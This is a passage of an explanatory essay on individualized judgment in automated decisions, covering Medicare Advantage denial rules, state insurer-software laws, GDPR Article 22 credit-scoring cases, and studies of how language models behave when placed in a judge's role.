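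The current wording of the federal rule on medical necessity, 42 CFR 422.101(c), has applied to Medicare Advantage plans since January 2024, after many of the denials in the Lokken case. A plan must apply Medicare's coverage criteria and consider whether the care is reasonable and necessary. It must also base its decision on the patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes, and involve its medical director where appropriate.

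The plan has to consider the treating doctor's recommendation but does not have to follow it. Judges and juries in capital cases have the same duty toward mitigating evidence.

Another rule, 42 CFR 422.566(d), requires a physician or another health professional with suitable expertise to review a decision before a plan denies care as medically unnecessary. Approvals don't require this review, so a plan may let software approve care.

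In February 2024 the Medicare agency issued guidance allowing plans to use algorithms to assist with coverage decisions. A plan breaks the rules, however, if its algorithm determines coverage "based on a larger data set instead of the individual patient's medical history," the physician's recommendations or the clinical notes. Software may help predict how long a patient will stay in nursing care, but a plan may not end her care because of that prediction alone. The plan must reassess her and find that she no longer qualifies for that level of care.

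The words "instead of" allow an insurer to argue that a tool such as nH Predict uses the larger data set together with a patient's medical history. nH Predict reportedly uses the patient's diagnosis and physical function, and the regulation lists both as examples of medical history.

The nursing example is harder to answer because the tool estimates when patients like her usually leave, while the plan has to determine whether she needs daily skilled care now. Even if 90 percent of similar patients go home by day 20, someone who can't stand on day 21 may still qualify. Staff can use the prediction to decide when to check on her and when to start arranging help at home, which is how UnitedHealth says it uses nH Predict.

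An older regulation on home health care, 42 CFR 409.44, applies the same idea to human reviewers, who may not deny care solely because of general inferences about patients with similar diagnoses or general data about how much care people use. Memorial Hermann Health Plan's *Medical Necessity Determinations* contains a similar ban, and Centene, another insurer, tells its Medicare plans to decide "on a case-by-case basis." These policies largely repeat the federal wording, so they are weak evidence of what reviewers do.

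### State laws

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. It requires an insurer's software to use the patient's clinical history and circumstances and bars determinations based "solely on a group dataset." The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent health professional must make that decision after considering the patient's history, circumstances and provider's recommendation.

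Other states have passed narrower laws or copied parts of California's:

| Law | In force | Limit on group data | Limit on who or what may deny care |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | Not the sole basis | A licensed clinician must decide |
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | None specific | Software may not make a denial, even partly |
| Maryland HB 820 | October 2025 | Not the sole basis | Software may not deny care |
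| Nebraska LB 77 | January 2026 | None specific | AI may not be the sole basis for a denial |
| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | None specific | A medical director must use independent judgment |

The ban on relying solely on group data probably excludes very little. Any tool that gives different patients different answers uses some information about each of them, even if only a diagnosis and an age. Even Ernest Burgess's parole tables would arguably have passed. California's requirement that a clinician decide is much stricter.

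Texas has the strictest rule on software. If a model's forecast is one of a doctor's reasons for a denial, the insurer may have trouble showing that the software did not "partly" make the decision. Wisconsin's rule on COMPAS scores at sentencing is looser.

It is not clear whether any regulator has yet penalized an insurer under these laws. Regulators in California and Texas can inspect or audit the software, so they could find violations even if no patient sues, but the public may hear little about it.

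The state laws would probably not have helped Lokken. If the Medicare Act overrides state statutes that require individualized evaluation, it probably also overrides state rules on how software evaluates Medicare Advantage claims. *Appeals court tosses lawsuit accusing UnitedHealth of misleading seniors* (Hilton, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court in California rejected a state-law challenge to UnitedHealthcare's marketing of these plans in July 2026, for a similar reason. Another federal law shields many employers' self-funded health plans from state insurance rules, so the state laws mainly protect people with other private coverage.

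### The doctor's forecast

Glennette Kell, another of the patients suing UnitedHealth, damaged her knee and an artery in her leg in August 2023. Surgeons immobilized the leg with a metal frame, and her doctor referred her for about three months of nursing care. The doctor must have based that figure on training and experience with other patients. Frederick Schauer would say that the doctor and nH Predict were both generalizing, and that the software had far more cases to generalize from. Given the research since Paul Meehl, the software might also predict the length of a stay more accurately.

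One reason to prefer the doctor is that she can revise her estimate as the patient's condition changes. If Kell had been walking after two weeks, a therapist would have noticed and the doctor would probably have shortened the estimate. A prediction based only on Kell's condition at admission would have stayed the same. In the terms that David Enoch and colleagues use, the doctor's belief is more sensitive to the truth. But software that read the therapist's notes every day could be sensitive too, so this argument supports using current evidence about the patient, whether a person or software reads it.

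The argument for a human decision-maker is more about responsibility. Kell alleges that after each denial she asked which doctor had decided she no longer needed care, and that the company refused to tell her. A physician can explain a decision and can lose their license. This protection is limited, because the insurer employs the medical directors and gains when they deny care. A treating doctor who works for a facility that earns more from longer stays may not be neutral either.

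Federal law and California law both require that a coverage denial rest on evidence about the individual patient and involve a human professional. Both allow the judgment to draw on generalizations, since no doctor could judge without them.

An insurer could meet part of the requirement by feeding the patient's whole record into the model. The model would then no longer substitute a larger data set for her history, but it would still interpret that history by comparing her with other people. If it only predicted her length of stay, the insurer would still have to reassess her before ending coverage. A model that used that day's notes to assess whether she still needed daily skilled care would address the coverage question directly, but a professional would still have to review any denial. In California that professional would have to make the decision, and in Texas the insurer might not be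 able to use the model's assessment at all.

How much the review protects her depends on how carefully the professional does it. UnitedHealth has about 16 coordinators for every medical director. If each coordinator referred two cases a day, a director working eight hours would have about 15 minutes for each patient. That may be enough time to notice that she can't stand, if her records mention it.

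## The European right not to be subject to a solely automated decision

California and Texas stop software from refusing medical care by itself. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that took effect in May 2018, is much broader. It covers loans, jobs, public benefits and most other serious decisions about a person. The idea already appeared in a French law of 1978, which barred courts from basing a judgment about someone's conduct on an automated profile of their personality.

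Article 22 entitles people to human involvement in at least some stage of a decision, but it is less clear that the person involved must weigh the facts of the case.

### What the article requires

Article 22 applies when an organization makes a decision about a person based solely on automated processing, and the decision has legal effects on her or affects her about as seriously. The GDPR's preamble gives as examples a lender that automatically refuses an online loan application and an employer that recruits online without human involvement. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using software and personal data to evaluate or predict such things as someone's health, finances, reliability or performance at work.

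These decisions are illegal unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorized by law, or made with her explicit consent. An organization that relies on a contract or consent must still let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. The limits are tighter for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or ethnic origin.

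In many cases, then, the right is only to have a person review the decision after it is made. Suppose an online lender's software refuses Marta Lind a loan because she missed three payments last year. If automation counts as necessary for the lender's contracts, the software may make the decision, and Lind can ask for human review only afterward. She could then explain that she missed the payments because she was in the hospital after a car crash, and that she has since paid them all.

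The GDPR does not cover criminal justice. A separate 2016 directive lets national laws authorize automated decisions there if people can at least obtain human intervention.

### A score that counts as a decision

Many German lenders buy credit scores from a private agency called SCHUFA. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained that SCHUFA assigns a person to a group with comparable characteristics (her reference class) and predicts that she will behave as the others in it did.

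A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to delete some entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that lenders made the decisions, not SCHUFA.

If the court had accepted this, nobody would have owed OQ an explanation. SCHUFA would not have made a decision, and the bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates a score. On December 7, 2023, the CJEU ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse almost every consumer whose score is too low. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organization can violate it even if nobody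 complains.

It can be hard to tell from a lender's refusal rate how strongly it relies on a score. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores. If its staff would have refused 90 of them anyway because of their incomes and debts, the score changed five decisions. If they would have refused only 40, it changed 55. For the same reason, it can be hard to tell whether a court has followed Wisconsin's rule that a risk score may not determine a criminal sentence.

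The CJEU left the German court to determine whether German law properly authorizes scoring, and did not decide whether OQ's score was right. German law requires a scientifically recognized statistical method and forbids scores that rest only on addresses. The German court doubted that these rules were enough, because the law regulates how companies use scores but not how agencies produce them.

The CJEU added that any law authorizing scoring must give people a right to human intervention. But an employee at SCHUFA could correct OQ's file without having any power to lend her money, and the bank employee who could approve her loan might not know what had lowered her score. Individualized judgment requires someone with both the facts and the authority to act on them, and splitting the decision between two companies makes such a person harder to find.

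### The explanation a company owes

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough. The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her information showing that her credit standing was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

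In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the agency had not explained itself properly. The Vienna city authorities, who had to enforce the ruling, decided that it had already said enough. CK went back to court, and the judges appointed an expert, who thought the agency should disclose CK's data, the formula and the value it had given her for each factor. The expert also thought it should list the scores it had given other people in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether it had really used that formula.

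On February 27, 2025, the CJEU held that people in her position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because most people could not follow either. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much of it the person may see.

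Such an explanation can help an applicant correct an error in her data. In an invented example, a phone company accepts customers with at least 50 points. One applicant gets 20 for her payment record, 12 for her age and 9 for three years at the same address, at 3 points a year. Her total is 41, so the company could tell her that three more years at her address would have been enough. If she has in fact lived there for six years, she can prove it and get the contract.

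But she may have moved three years ago to look after her dying father. The explanation would help her see why that matters, but the formula has no input for it. The CJEU said the explanation's main purpose is to let people state their view and contest the decision. Contesting it helps this applicant only if someone at the company can depart from the formula.

The explanation also comes only after the refusal, so it does not give the advance notice that Renée Jorgensen asks for. CK could use what she learned when she next applied for a contract, but she could not change her age.

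### Changes in Brussels and London

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU data laws. The article would list the conditions under which organizations may make solely automated decisions, instead of stating a right. It would also make clear that automation can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. Regulators have interpreted "necessary" more strictly, so someone like Lind can argue that the lender should have had a person decide from the start.

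The package also included changes to the EU's AI Act, but lawmakers handled those separately because some of that act's deadlines fell in August 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). The privacy changes have moved more slowly. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) went to national delegations in February. In March the digital rights network EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22's structure (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026).

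Barczentewicz (2026), who supports the reform, complained in June in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that the Council was cutting the binding text, expanding the preamble and leaving more for regulators to interpret. The 2016 wording applies until the European Parliament and the Council agree on a change.

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main privacy provisions took effect in February 2026, organizations may fully automate most decisions that significantly affect a person. They must tell the person about the decision and let her respond, obtain human intervention, and contest the result. The prohibition still applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data.

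If Lind's lender could already rely on the contract exception, the British change makes little difference to her. It matters more for an agency such as SCHUFA, which may have no contract with the people it scores. The act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement," and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

### A ban on predicting crime from a profile

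Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling or an assessment of personality traits. The preamble lists nationality, place of residence, number of children, debts and type of car as examples of the information such a prediction might use. It connects the ban to the presumption of innocence and states that people should be judged on their actual behavior.

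Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, but that assessment must already be based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. Customs officers may also use software that draws on known smuggling routes to predict where drugs will be found, because that does not involve profiling anyone.

This ban comes closer than Article 22 to the demand for evidence about a person's own conduct. If software flags a man as a likely burglar because of his debts and his car, an officer needs a fact that links him to a crime before she can act on the flag, however carefully she has thought about it.

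The ban is harder to apply to people who have already been convicted. A conviction is an objective fact about one crime, but a parole board would use it to predict another. The act classifies tools that assess the risk of reoffending as high-risk, and so subject to extra duties, if they don't rely solely on profiling. Since "profiling" covers almost any automated evaluation of personal data, it isn't clear how much else such a tool must rely on.

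### Huq's case against a right to a human

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), University of Chicago law professor Aziz Huq argues that no general right of this kind is justified. He limits his argument to decisions that officials make in large numbers and where past cases allow good predictions, such as bail and welfare decisions. He would leave moral questions, and therefore most trials, to people.

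He first considers accuracy. American law promises people a process that keeps errors to an acceptable level, not a correct decision. Software often makes fewer mistakes than people on the tasks that both can do. Software that makes more mistakes about one race than another is a serious problem, but people can make the same unequal mistakes, and more of them.

Huq also doubts that taking part in a decision has enough value in itself to justify the right. A welfare applicant may find it humiliating to have a stranger examine her life, and the stranger may dislike her. She may understand a judge's reasoning no better than a computer's. Some people hope that a human will show mercy, but Huq replies that nobody has a right to mercy.

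That reply is inadequate because a person can be entitled to have a request considered without being entitled to have it granted. James Tyrone Woodson, for example, was in this position when he faced the death penalty.

Huq thinks the best argument for human review is that people know things about themselves that the software does not. He cites the writer Cathy O'Neil's example of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. A conscientious official discovered the mistake.

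Huq objects that a reviewer who corrects some errors will introduce others. When the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled. In two studies he cites, probation officers who overrode a risk tool made its predictions less accurate, and most bail judges in other research did the same. He doubts that reviewing only refusals would help. The people who appeal may be those with money or education rather than those with good cases, and a reviewer can't easily tell an honest story from a false one.

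In a hypothetical example, a program refuses 1,000 applicants, 40 of them wrongly. A reviewer catches 60 percent of the wrong refusals, which is 24, but she also reverses 5 percent of the 960 correct ones, which is 48. Total errors rise from 40 to 64, but wrong refusals fall from 40 to 16. The review is worthwhile if wrongly refusing someone is more than twice as bad as wrongly accepting someone. That seems plausible for housing assistance, though Huq points out that giving money to the wrong applicant may deprive a needier one.

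The override studies are also less relevant to Taylor's case than Huq suggests. The probation officers were making forecasts, which people do badly, whereas the official who helped Taylor was checking whether a record was accurate, which a person with the documents can do well. An agency could let reviewers correct facts without letting them replace the software's forecast with their own.

Finally, Huq argues that the claim to be treated as an individual doesn't favor human decision-makers as such, because a machine can use evidence about a particular person and a human official can rely on crude statistics. He sees no obvious objection to using group data for predictions. For judgments about past acts, he accepts the point that David Enoch and colleagues make about incentives, but replies that deterrence is the state's interest, not the defendant's. He does not consider Jorgensen's argument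 that a person can object to bearing the burden of other people's crimes.

Huq proposes a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. Courts could require sound training data and compliance with industry standards, and regulators could test the whole system. These checks would protect people who never appeal. But a well-calibrated program can still be wrong about Lind.

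### What a reviewer might notice

According to Binns, a reviewer who looks beyond the model's inputs can serve what German lawyers call *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, or justice in the particular case. Lind's lender never thought to ask whether applicants had missed payments because they were in the hospital, but a reviewer can still see why that matters.

Huq could answer that the lender should add the question. That would help later applicants who have been in the hospital, but not those whose circumstances nobody foresaw. The lender also has to learn that the question is missing. Huq accepts that reviewing individual cases may help uncover faults in a system, so his tests and Binns's reviewers are less like alternatives than Huq implies.

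Binns claims only that a reviewer "may be able to" do justice in the particular case. Whether she does depends on how she works.

### The reviewer who approves nearly everything

In 2014 Polish job centers began using software to sort unemployed people into three categories, and a person's category affected the help they could get. Staff could change the category, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, they did so in only 0.58 percent of cases.

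That rate suggests rubber-stamping but does not prove it. Suppose software makes 1,000 refusals and 20 are wrong. A perfect reviewer would uphold 980, or 98 percent. A reviewer who reversed 20 at random would uphold the same share and would probably catch none of the mistakes. To tell the two apart, a regulator has to check which decisions the reviewer changes. It could slip cases with known errors into the reviewer's workload and count how many she catches.

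A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a test of this kind. Hotline workers there see a risk score for each report of child abuse or neglect and decide which reports to investigate. For a time, the software miscalculated some of the scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though some overrides required a supervisor's approval. This supports Binns's argument, since the workers, who also had the caller's account and other records, noticed that something was wrong. It doesn't show that they could have improved on correctly calculated scores.

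European law tries not to count human reviewers who contribute nothing to a decision. In 2018 the EU's data protection authorities advised that a reviewer counts only if she has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court found that the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola made automated decisions when they assigned rides, set prices and deactivated the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud (Biber, *Between Humans and Machines*, 2024). Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the deactivations, but the court thought their involvement was little more than symbolic.

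Ben Green doubts that better definitions will solve the problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 such policies and argued that human reviewers mostly cannot do what the policies expect. Worse, an agency can use a reviewer to defend a bad tool and then blame her when it fails. He would require an agency to show that the tool is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works before using either.

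A reviewer who approves everything gives Lind no more individual attention than the software does, which is a problem for Binns's argument. She is also a problem for Huq's comparison between human and machine errors, because she adds expense, delay and a false impression that someone has considered the case, but no errors.

### The machine that accepts new facts

Suppose the lender lets Lind write a letter, and a language model with the power to approve the loan reads it, checks the dates of her hospital stay and approves. Nobody had programmed the model to ask about hospitals, but it took her explanation into account and changed the result.

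Huq would see no reason to add a human if the model performed well in tests. Binns's objection that people with the same inputs get the same output is weaker here, because anything Lind writes can become an input. She would still depend on the model to weigh her letter sensibly, just as she would depend on a human reviewer to do so.

Under Article 22, whether a decision is solely automated depends on human involvement, not on how individually the person was considered. A refusal by the model would still be solely automated even if the model had processed the letter and so given her individualized consideration. If a loan officer had skimmed the letter, looked at the score and refused her, she would have received little individualized consideration, but the decision might not be solely automated, provided that the officer had real authority and some influence on the result.

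Human intervention is the only safeguard in Article 22 that requires a person. Software could receive Lind's point of view and reconsider a decision she contests. If the model had refused her after reading about the hospital, a human reviewer would help her mainly if they could check facts the model had misread, or approve a loan that the lender's policy required the model to refuse.

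## Language models in the judge's role

Developers train a language model on an enormous body of text, and it produces text in reply to text. It can read a whole case file, consider facts that no form lists, and respond to an argument. Of the six ways to make a model depend more on the particular person, the hardest was considering facts the model has no input for, and a language model does this by default. When Nora Pike tells the parole board about her sister's offer, somebody still has to judge how much the offer lowers a 34 percent risk. A language model would include that judgment in its answer, but nobody could identify it there or check it.

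But anyone who has a case file can resubmit it to a language model with one fact changed and see whether the decision changes. Researchers can't run that test on a judge. In Harris County, court data could not show whether a magistrate would have decided one defendant's case differently on different facts.

Few courts let a model decide anything yet. In a survey of US federal judges, 22.4 percent said they used AI tools weekly or daily, mostly for legal research (Northwestern University, *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, 2026).

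### Precedent and remorse

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), which first appeared in January 2025, repeats an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn ran on 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. The new version uses GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in May 2024, as the judge.

The case is an appeal by a military commander convicted of aiding war crimes by supporting an allied army. The legal question is whether prosecutors had to prove that he directed his help specifically at the crimes. Half the participants received a precedent that said no, which favored upholding the conviction, and half received one that said yes, which favored reversing it. The commander was either Ante Horvat, who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or Borislav Vuković, who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. The published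 differences between the groups imply that they upheld the conviction at these rates:

| Precedent favors | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Remorseful | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Upholding | Unrepentant | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reversing | Remorseful | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Reversing | Unrepentant | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The 31 judges were spread over four versions, so each of their percentages rests on a handful of people. Still, the gap between 40 and 100 percent is hard to explain unless Horvat's remorse moved some judges. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons.

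Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a formalist, meaning that it followed the law and ignored everything else. Precedent changed its rate of upholding convictions by 22 percentage points, while the defendant's character made no significant difference. The label is a little generous, because GPT-4o upheld 76 percent of convictions even when precedent favored reversal. If a court ran the model many times and took the majority answer, it would uphold the conviction in all four versions of the case, regardless of precedent or the defendant's character. If the court ran it only once, the result would depend partly on chance, since 24 of the researchers' 100 runs came out differently when repeated with the same settings.

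Horvat's remorse after the war has little bearing on whether he aided the crimes, so GPT-4o could ignore it and still treat him as an individual. The right in Woodson v. North Carolina concerns the sentence, not the verdict. The small effect of instructions is more worrying. When the researchers told the model to take sympathy into account, it often acknowledged Horvat's reconciliation work in its written reasons and then dismissed it. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, who would weigh morality and policy as well as legal rules, it still upheld his conviction and gave policy reasons.

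Results for newer models varied. Gemini 3 Pro followed precedent and showed no effect of sympathy. Llama 4 Scout was more lenient toward the remorseful man, as was GPT-4.1 at one of two randomness settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at one setting, was more likely to uphold the remorseful man's conviction than the unrepentant man's.

### A standard applied like a rule

In *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), the same researchers gave GPT-5 a more ordinary case that 61 federal judges had decided in 2017 and 2018. A woman is badly hurt as a passenger in her friend's car, and her pain and other losses without a market price are valued at $750,000. Kansas caps damages for such losses at $250,000 and Nebraska does not, so the judge must decide which state's law applies.

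Some participants judged the case in Wyoming, where a rule requires applying the law of the state where the crash happened. Others judged it in South Dakota, where a standard calls for the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the case. The original experimenters took that to be the state where both friends lived.

GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, and the judges gave it 52 percent of the time. Averaged over the versions of the case, the judges gave it about 77 percent of the time under the rule and 45 percent under the standard. They applied the cap less often than the law seemed to require, perhaps because they thought it unjust to leave a badly injured woman with a third of her losses, though some had apparently just mistaken where she lived.

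Among the other models, Gemini 3 Pro gave the expected answer every time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92 percent of the time, GPT-4o 90 percent and o4-mini 79 percent. GPT-4.1 gave it only 50 percent of the time, because it chose the friends' home state regardless of which law governed.

Posner and Saran doubt that the judges who departed from the expected answer in South Dakota were wrong. Under the standard, a judge considers where the injury and the careless driving happened, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centered. Whether or not it was the best reading of the law, one judge's choice of Kansas was an individualized judgment. The judge chose Kansas because the friends had no special relationship such as marriage, the car came from a Kansas rental company, and the woman had spent a long time in a Kansas hospital.

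GPT-5 chose the friends' home state in all 100 South Dakota runs, so it applied the standard as if it were a rule. A driver or an insurer might welcome that consistency. But the experiment can't show whether GPT-5 would have recognized a good reason for an exception, because the researchers varied only where the friends lived and crashed, which state's law governed the choice, and which friend was more likable, not the length of the hospital stay or the friends' relationship.

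### Facts that ought to matter and facts that ought not

A sentencing decision is a fairer test, because remorse and hardship are relevant there. *ChJGBench* (2026), which tests Chinese judgments written by models, checks whether the reasoning recognizes any circumstance that supports leniency, such as a confession, remorse, or the victim's forgiveness. But a model can recognize a fact without giving it any weight, as GPT-4o did with Horvat's reconciliation work.

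*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) measured how a defendant's remorse and background affected the severity of language models playing jurors. The models were assigned different backgrounds and read a statement from the defendant. Remorse made a sizable minority of them less severe. A match between the defendant's background and the juror's had a clearer effect, seen in a substantial majority of models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.3. One juror played by GPT-5-mini wrote, "As a mother I feel deep compassion." These models were responding to details about the individual defendant, but she should not get a lighter sentence because a model was told to play someone like her.

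The order of the arguments should not matter either. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) gave 20 model versions the facts of 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, along with an argument for each side written by other models. Swapping the order of the arguments changed the winner in 11 percent of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 58 percent for GPT-5 nano on its lowest reasoning setting.

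The apparent effect of argument order on Gemini 3.1 Pro may be ordinary randomness, since the model gave its usual answer only about 90 percent of the time when it saw no arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer at least 95 percent of the time without arguments, yet swapping the order of the arguments changed 16 to 18 percent of its results.

Every model also responded to the quality of the advocacy. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, the strongest won from 63 percent to more than 90 percent of the time, depending on which model was judging. Some of this is desirable, because a hearing is pointless if nothing a person argues can change the result. But a judge who is too easily persuaded gives the case to whoever has the better lawyer. Suttle and Lillis also tested models by showing them only the argument for the side they had rejected. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer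 in 11 to 18 percent of trials if the argument came with a fresh copy of the case, and in 55 to 66 percent if it came as a reply to the model's own earlier decision. With Claude as the judge, a prisoner could do much better by complaining after a refusal than by making the same points beforehand. GPT-5.1 changed its answer less often when the argument came as a reply.

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) gave language models an invented discrimination suit and varied only the employer's prestige. On average, GPT-5 in its thinking mode awarded the workers $13.9 million against an ordinary firm and $21.8 million against a prestigious one. Gemini 2.5 Flash awarded $24.3 million and $74.5 million, a ratio close to the threefold gap found in human cases. Each average comes from about ten runs, so these figures are uncertain.

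Models may also misapply exceptions written into a rule. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that leading models answered all 43 of its straightforward eligibility questions correctly but did poorly on rules whose exceptions have their own exceptions, which are common in benefits law.

The decision therefore has to respond to particulars correctly. It has to change in the right direction and by a sensible amount when a relevant fact changes, and stay the same when only the wording or order changes. Human judges often fail this test too, but a model's failures are much easier to detect. Before using a model, an agency could run thousands of altered case files through it and publish the results.

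### A judge who could be judged

The law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson would object to letting a language model decide a criminal case, even if it got every verdict right. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), they argue that people who judge others should themselves be liable to judgment under the same laws. A juror who convicts a man of robbery, for example, could later be tried under the same robbery law. They think this matters in a democracy because judging is something that equals do to one another.

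Judges are often unlikely to trade places with the people they judge. Few parole board members will ever sit in a getaway car because a husband has threatened them, and few federal judges will need disability benefits. The hearing officers in Harris County could in principle have been arrested themselves, but they still shouted defendants down. So role-reversibility does not ensure that a judge will listen or sympathize. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can answer that role-reversibility concerns the standing of the person who judges, regardless of how it affects the verdict. If so, a claim to a role-reversible judge differs from a claim to individualized judgment, since a fellow citizen who applied a rule without ever looking up from the form would satisfy only the first.

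The simulated juror's statement of compassion "as a mother" is an odd case for this view. It reads like the words of a person imagining herself in the defendant's place, but software wrote it, and nothing that happened to the defendant could happen to software.

Posner's reason for wanting a person is more practical. In an April 2026 lecture, he said that when a case could go either way, he wants a human to "flip the coin so we can argue about it" (University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*). The public can criticize a judge, and political leaders can influence who becomes one. A company or agency that chose the model could answer for it in a similar way, but for the whole system rather than for what happened to one defendant.

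### Equity, mercy and codified justice

In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman focus more on what kind of justice people will come to expect than on who decides. They distinguish equitable justice, in which a judge uses moral discretion to fit general principles to a case, from codified justice, which values uniform treatment above discretion. Courts have always mixed the two. They predict that machines will be so much better at codified justice that people will start to value it more and see judges' discretion as error.

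In the car accident experiment, GPT-5 scored 100 percent by the designers' measure and the judges scored 52 percent. A legislature that saw only those figures might conclude that the judges were incompetent. It could easily miss that the standard may have allowed some of the answers counted as wrong.

In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber welcomes the codified future. He imagines a country where a language model decides every case and will tell any citizen in advance exactly how it would rule on what they plan to do. He argues that anyone who reads statutes strictly by their words for the sake of predictability has to regard this as a utopia. The model would give people the advance notice that Renée Jorgensen asks for. But a woman whose husband is threatening her is unlikely to consult it before she gets into the car, and she needs a judge who will consider the threat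 afterward.

Martha Nussbaum defends that kind of judge in *Equity and Mercy* (1993). She begins with Aristotle, who thought that laws have to be general and so need correcting when a case does not fit them. He called this correction equity and compared it to the soft lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to the shape of a stone. She takes an account of mercy from the Roman philosopher Seneca. The merciful judge still finds the offender guilty, but looks at how he came to do wrong, much as the reader of a novel would, and remembers her own faults. Nussbaum thinks this attention tends to make punishment lighter because it reveals the obstacles the offender faced.

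A language model can write a detailed and moving account of James Tyrone Woodson's day, including the drinking, the blow to the face and the threat to kill him, but it has no faults of its own to remember. If self-examination matters because it makes judges more lenient toward people who deserve leniency, researchers can check whether a model imposes similar sentences without it. But no sentence a model imposes can make up for the lack of a judge who recognizes that she might have done the same, if Woodson is owed one. Human courts do not guarantee him such a judge either. After Jones v. Mississippi, even a juvenile facing life without parole is entitled only to a judge who has discretion and hears the evidence.

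### Volokh's reply

The law professor Eugene Volokh argued in 2019 that courts should assess an AI judge by what it produces, not by how it works. He proposed a contest in which experts compare its written opinions with those of human judges without knowing which are which. He would consider the AI good enough for the job if its opinions persuaded the experts at least as well as an average judge's. He chose persuasion as the test because lawyers often disagree about which decision is correct. Volokh would answer the objection that a machine has no wisdom or compassion by asking whether its opinions show the qualities that people want from wise and compassionate judges.

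Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, rejects putting a machine in the judge's role even if it always predicts how a good judge would rule. The prediction would come from correlations in legal texts, such as patterns of syntax, and he thinks that is the wrong basis for a decision. His objection resembles the one against convicting all 1,000 prisoners in the riot example, where nearly every verdict would be right but none would depend on what the particular prisoner did. The objection is weaker when a model's answer depends on the facts in the file. The reasons human judges give are not fully reliable either, since the judges who were apparently moved by Horvat's remorse gave purely legal reasons.

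Volokh is right that a defendant gains little from a judge with human feelings who reaches worse decisions. But his contest would miss many of the faults described above. An expert who reads one polished opinion can't tell whether the model would have written an equally polished one for the other side if the briefs had arrived in the opposite order. A better contest would compare the opinions a model writes for altered versions of the same case.

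The contest, like accuracy figures, also measures average performance. A model could persuade the experts in 95 cases out of 100 and still badly misread Pike's case. She would then need a way to appeal, and Volokh's test does not specify who should hear the appeal. A second run of the same model might repeat the mistake or change the answer simply because she had complained.

### What people on the receiving end think

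In 2018 Reuben Binns and five colleagues asked people about imaginary decisions by computers on matters such as loans and promotions. Their paper's title, *"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage,"* quotes a participant. People objected to being generalized about and found it undignified. Those who saw several styles of explanation tended to think a decision less fair when the explanation cited what had happened to a similar person, which is the most accurate description of how statistical prediction works.

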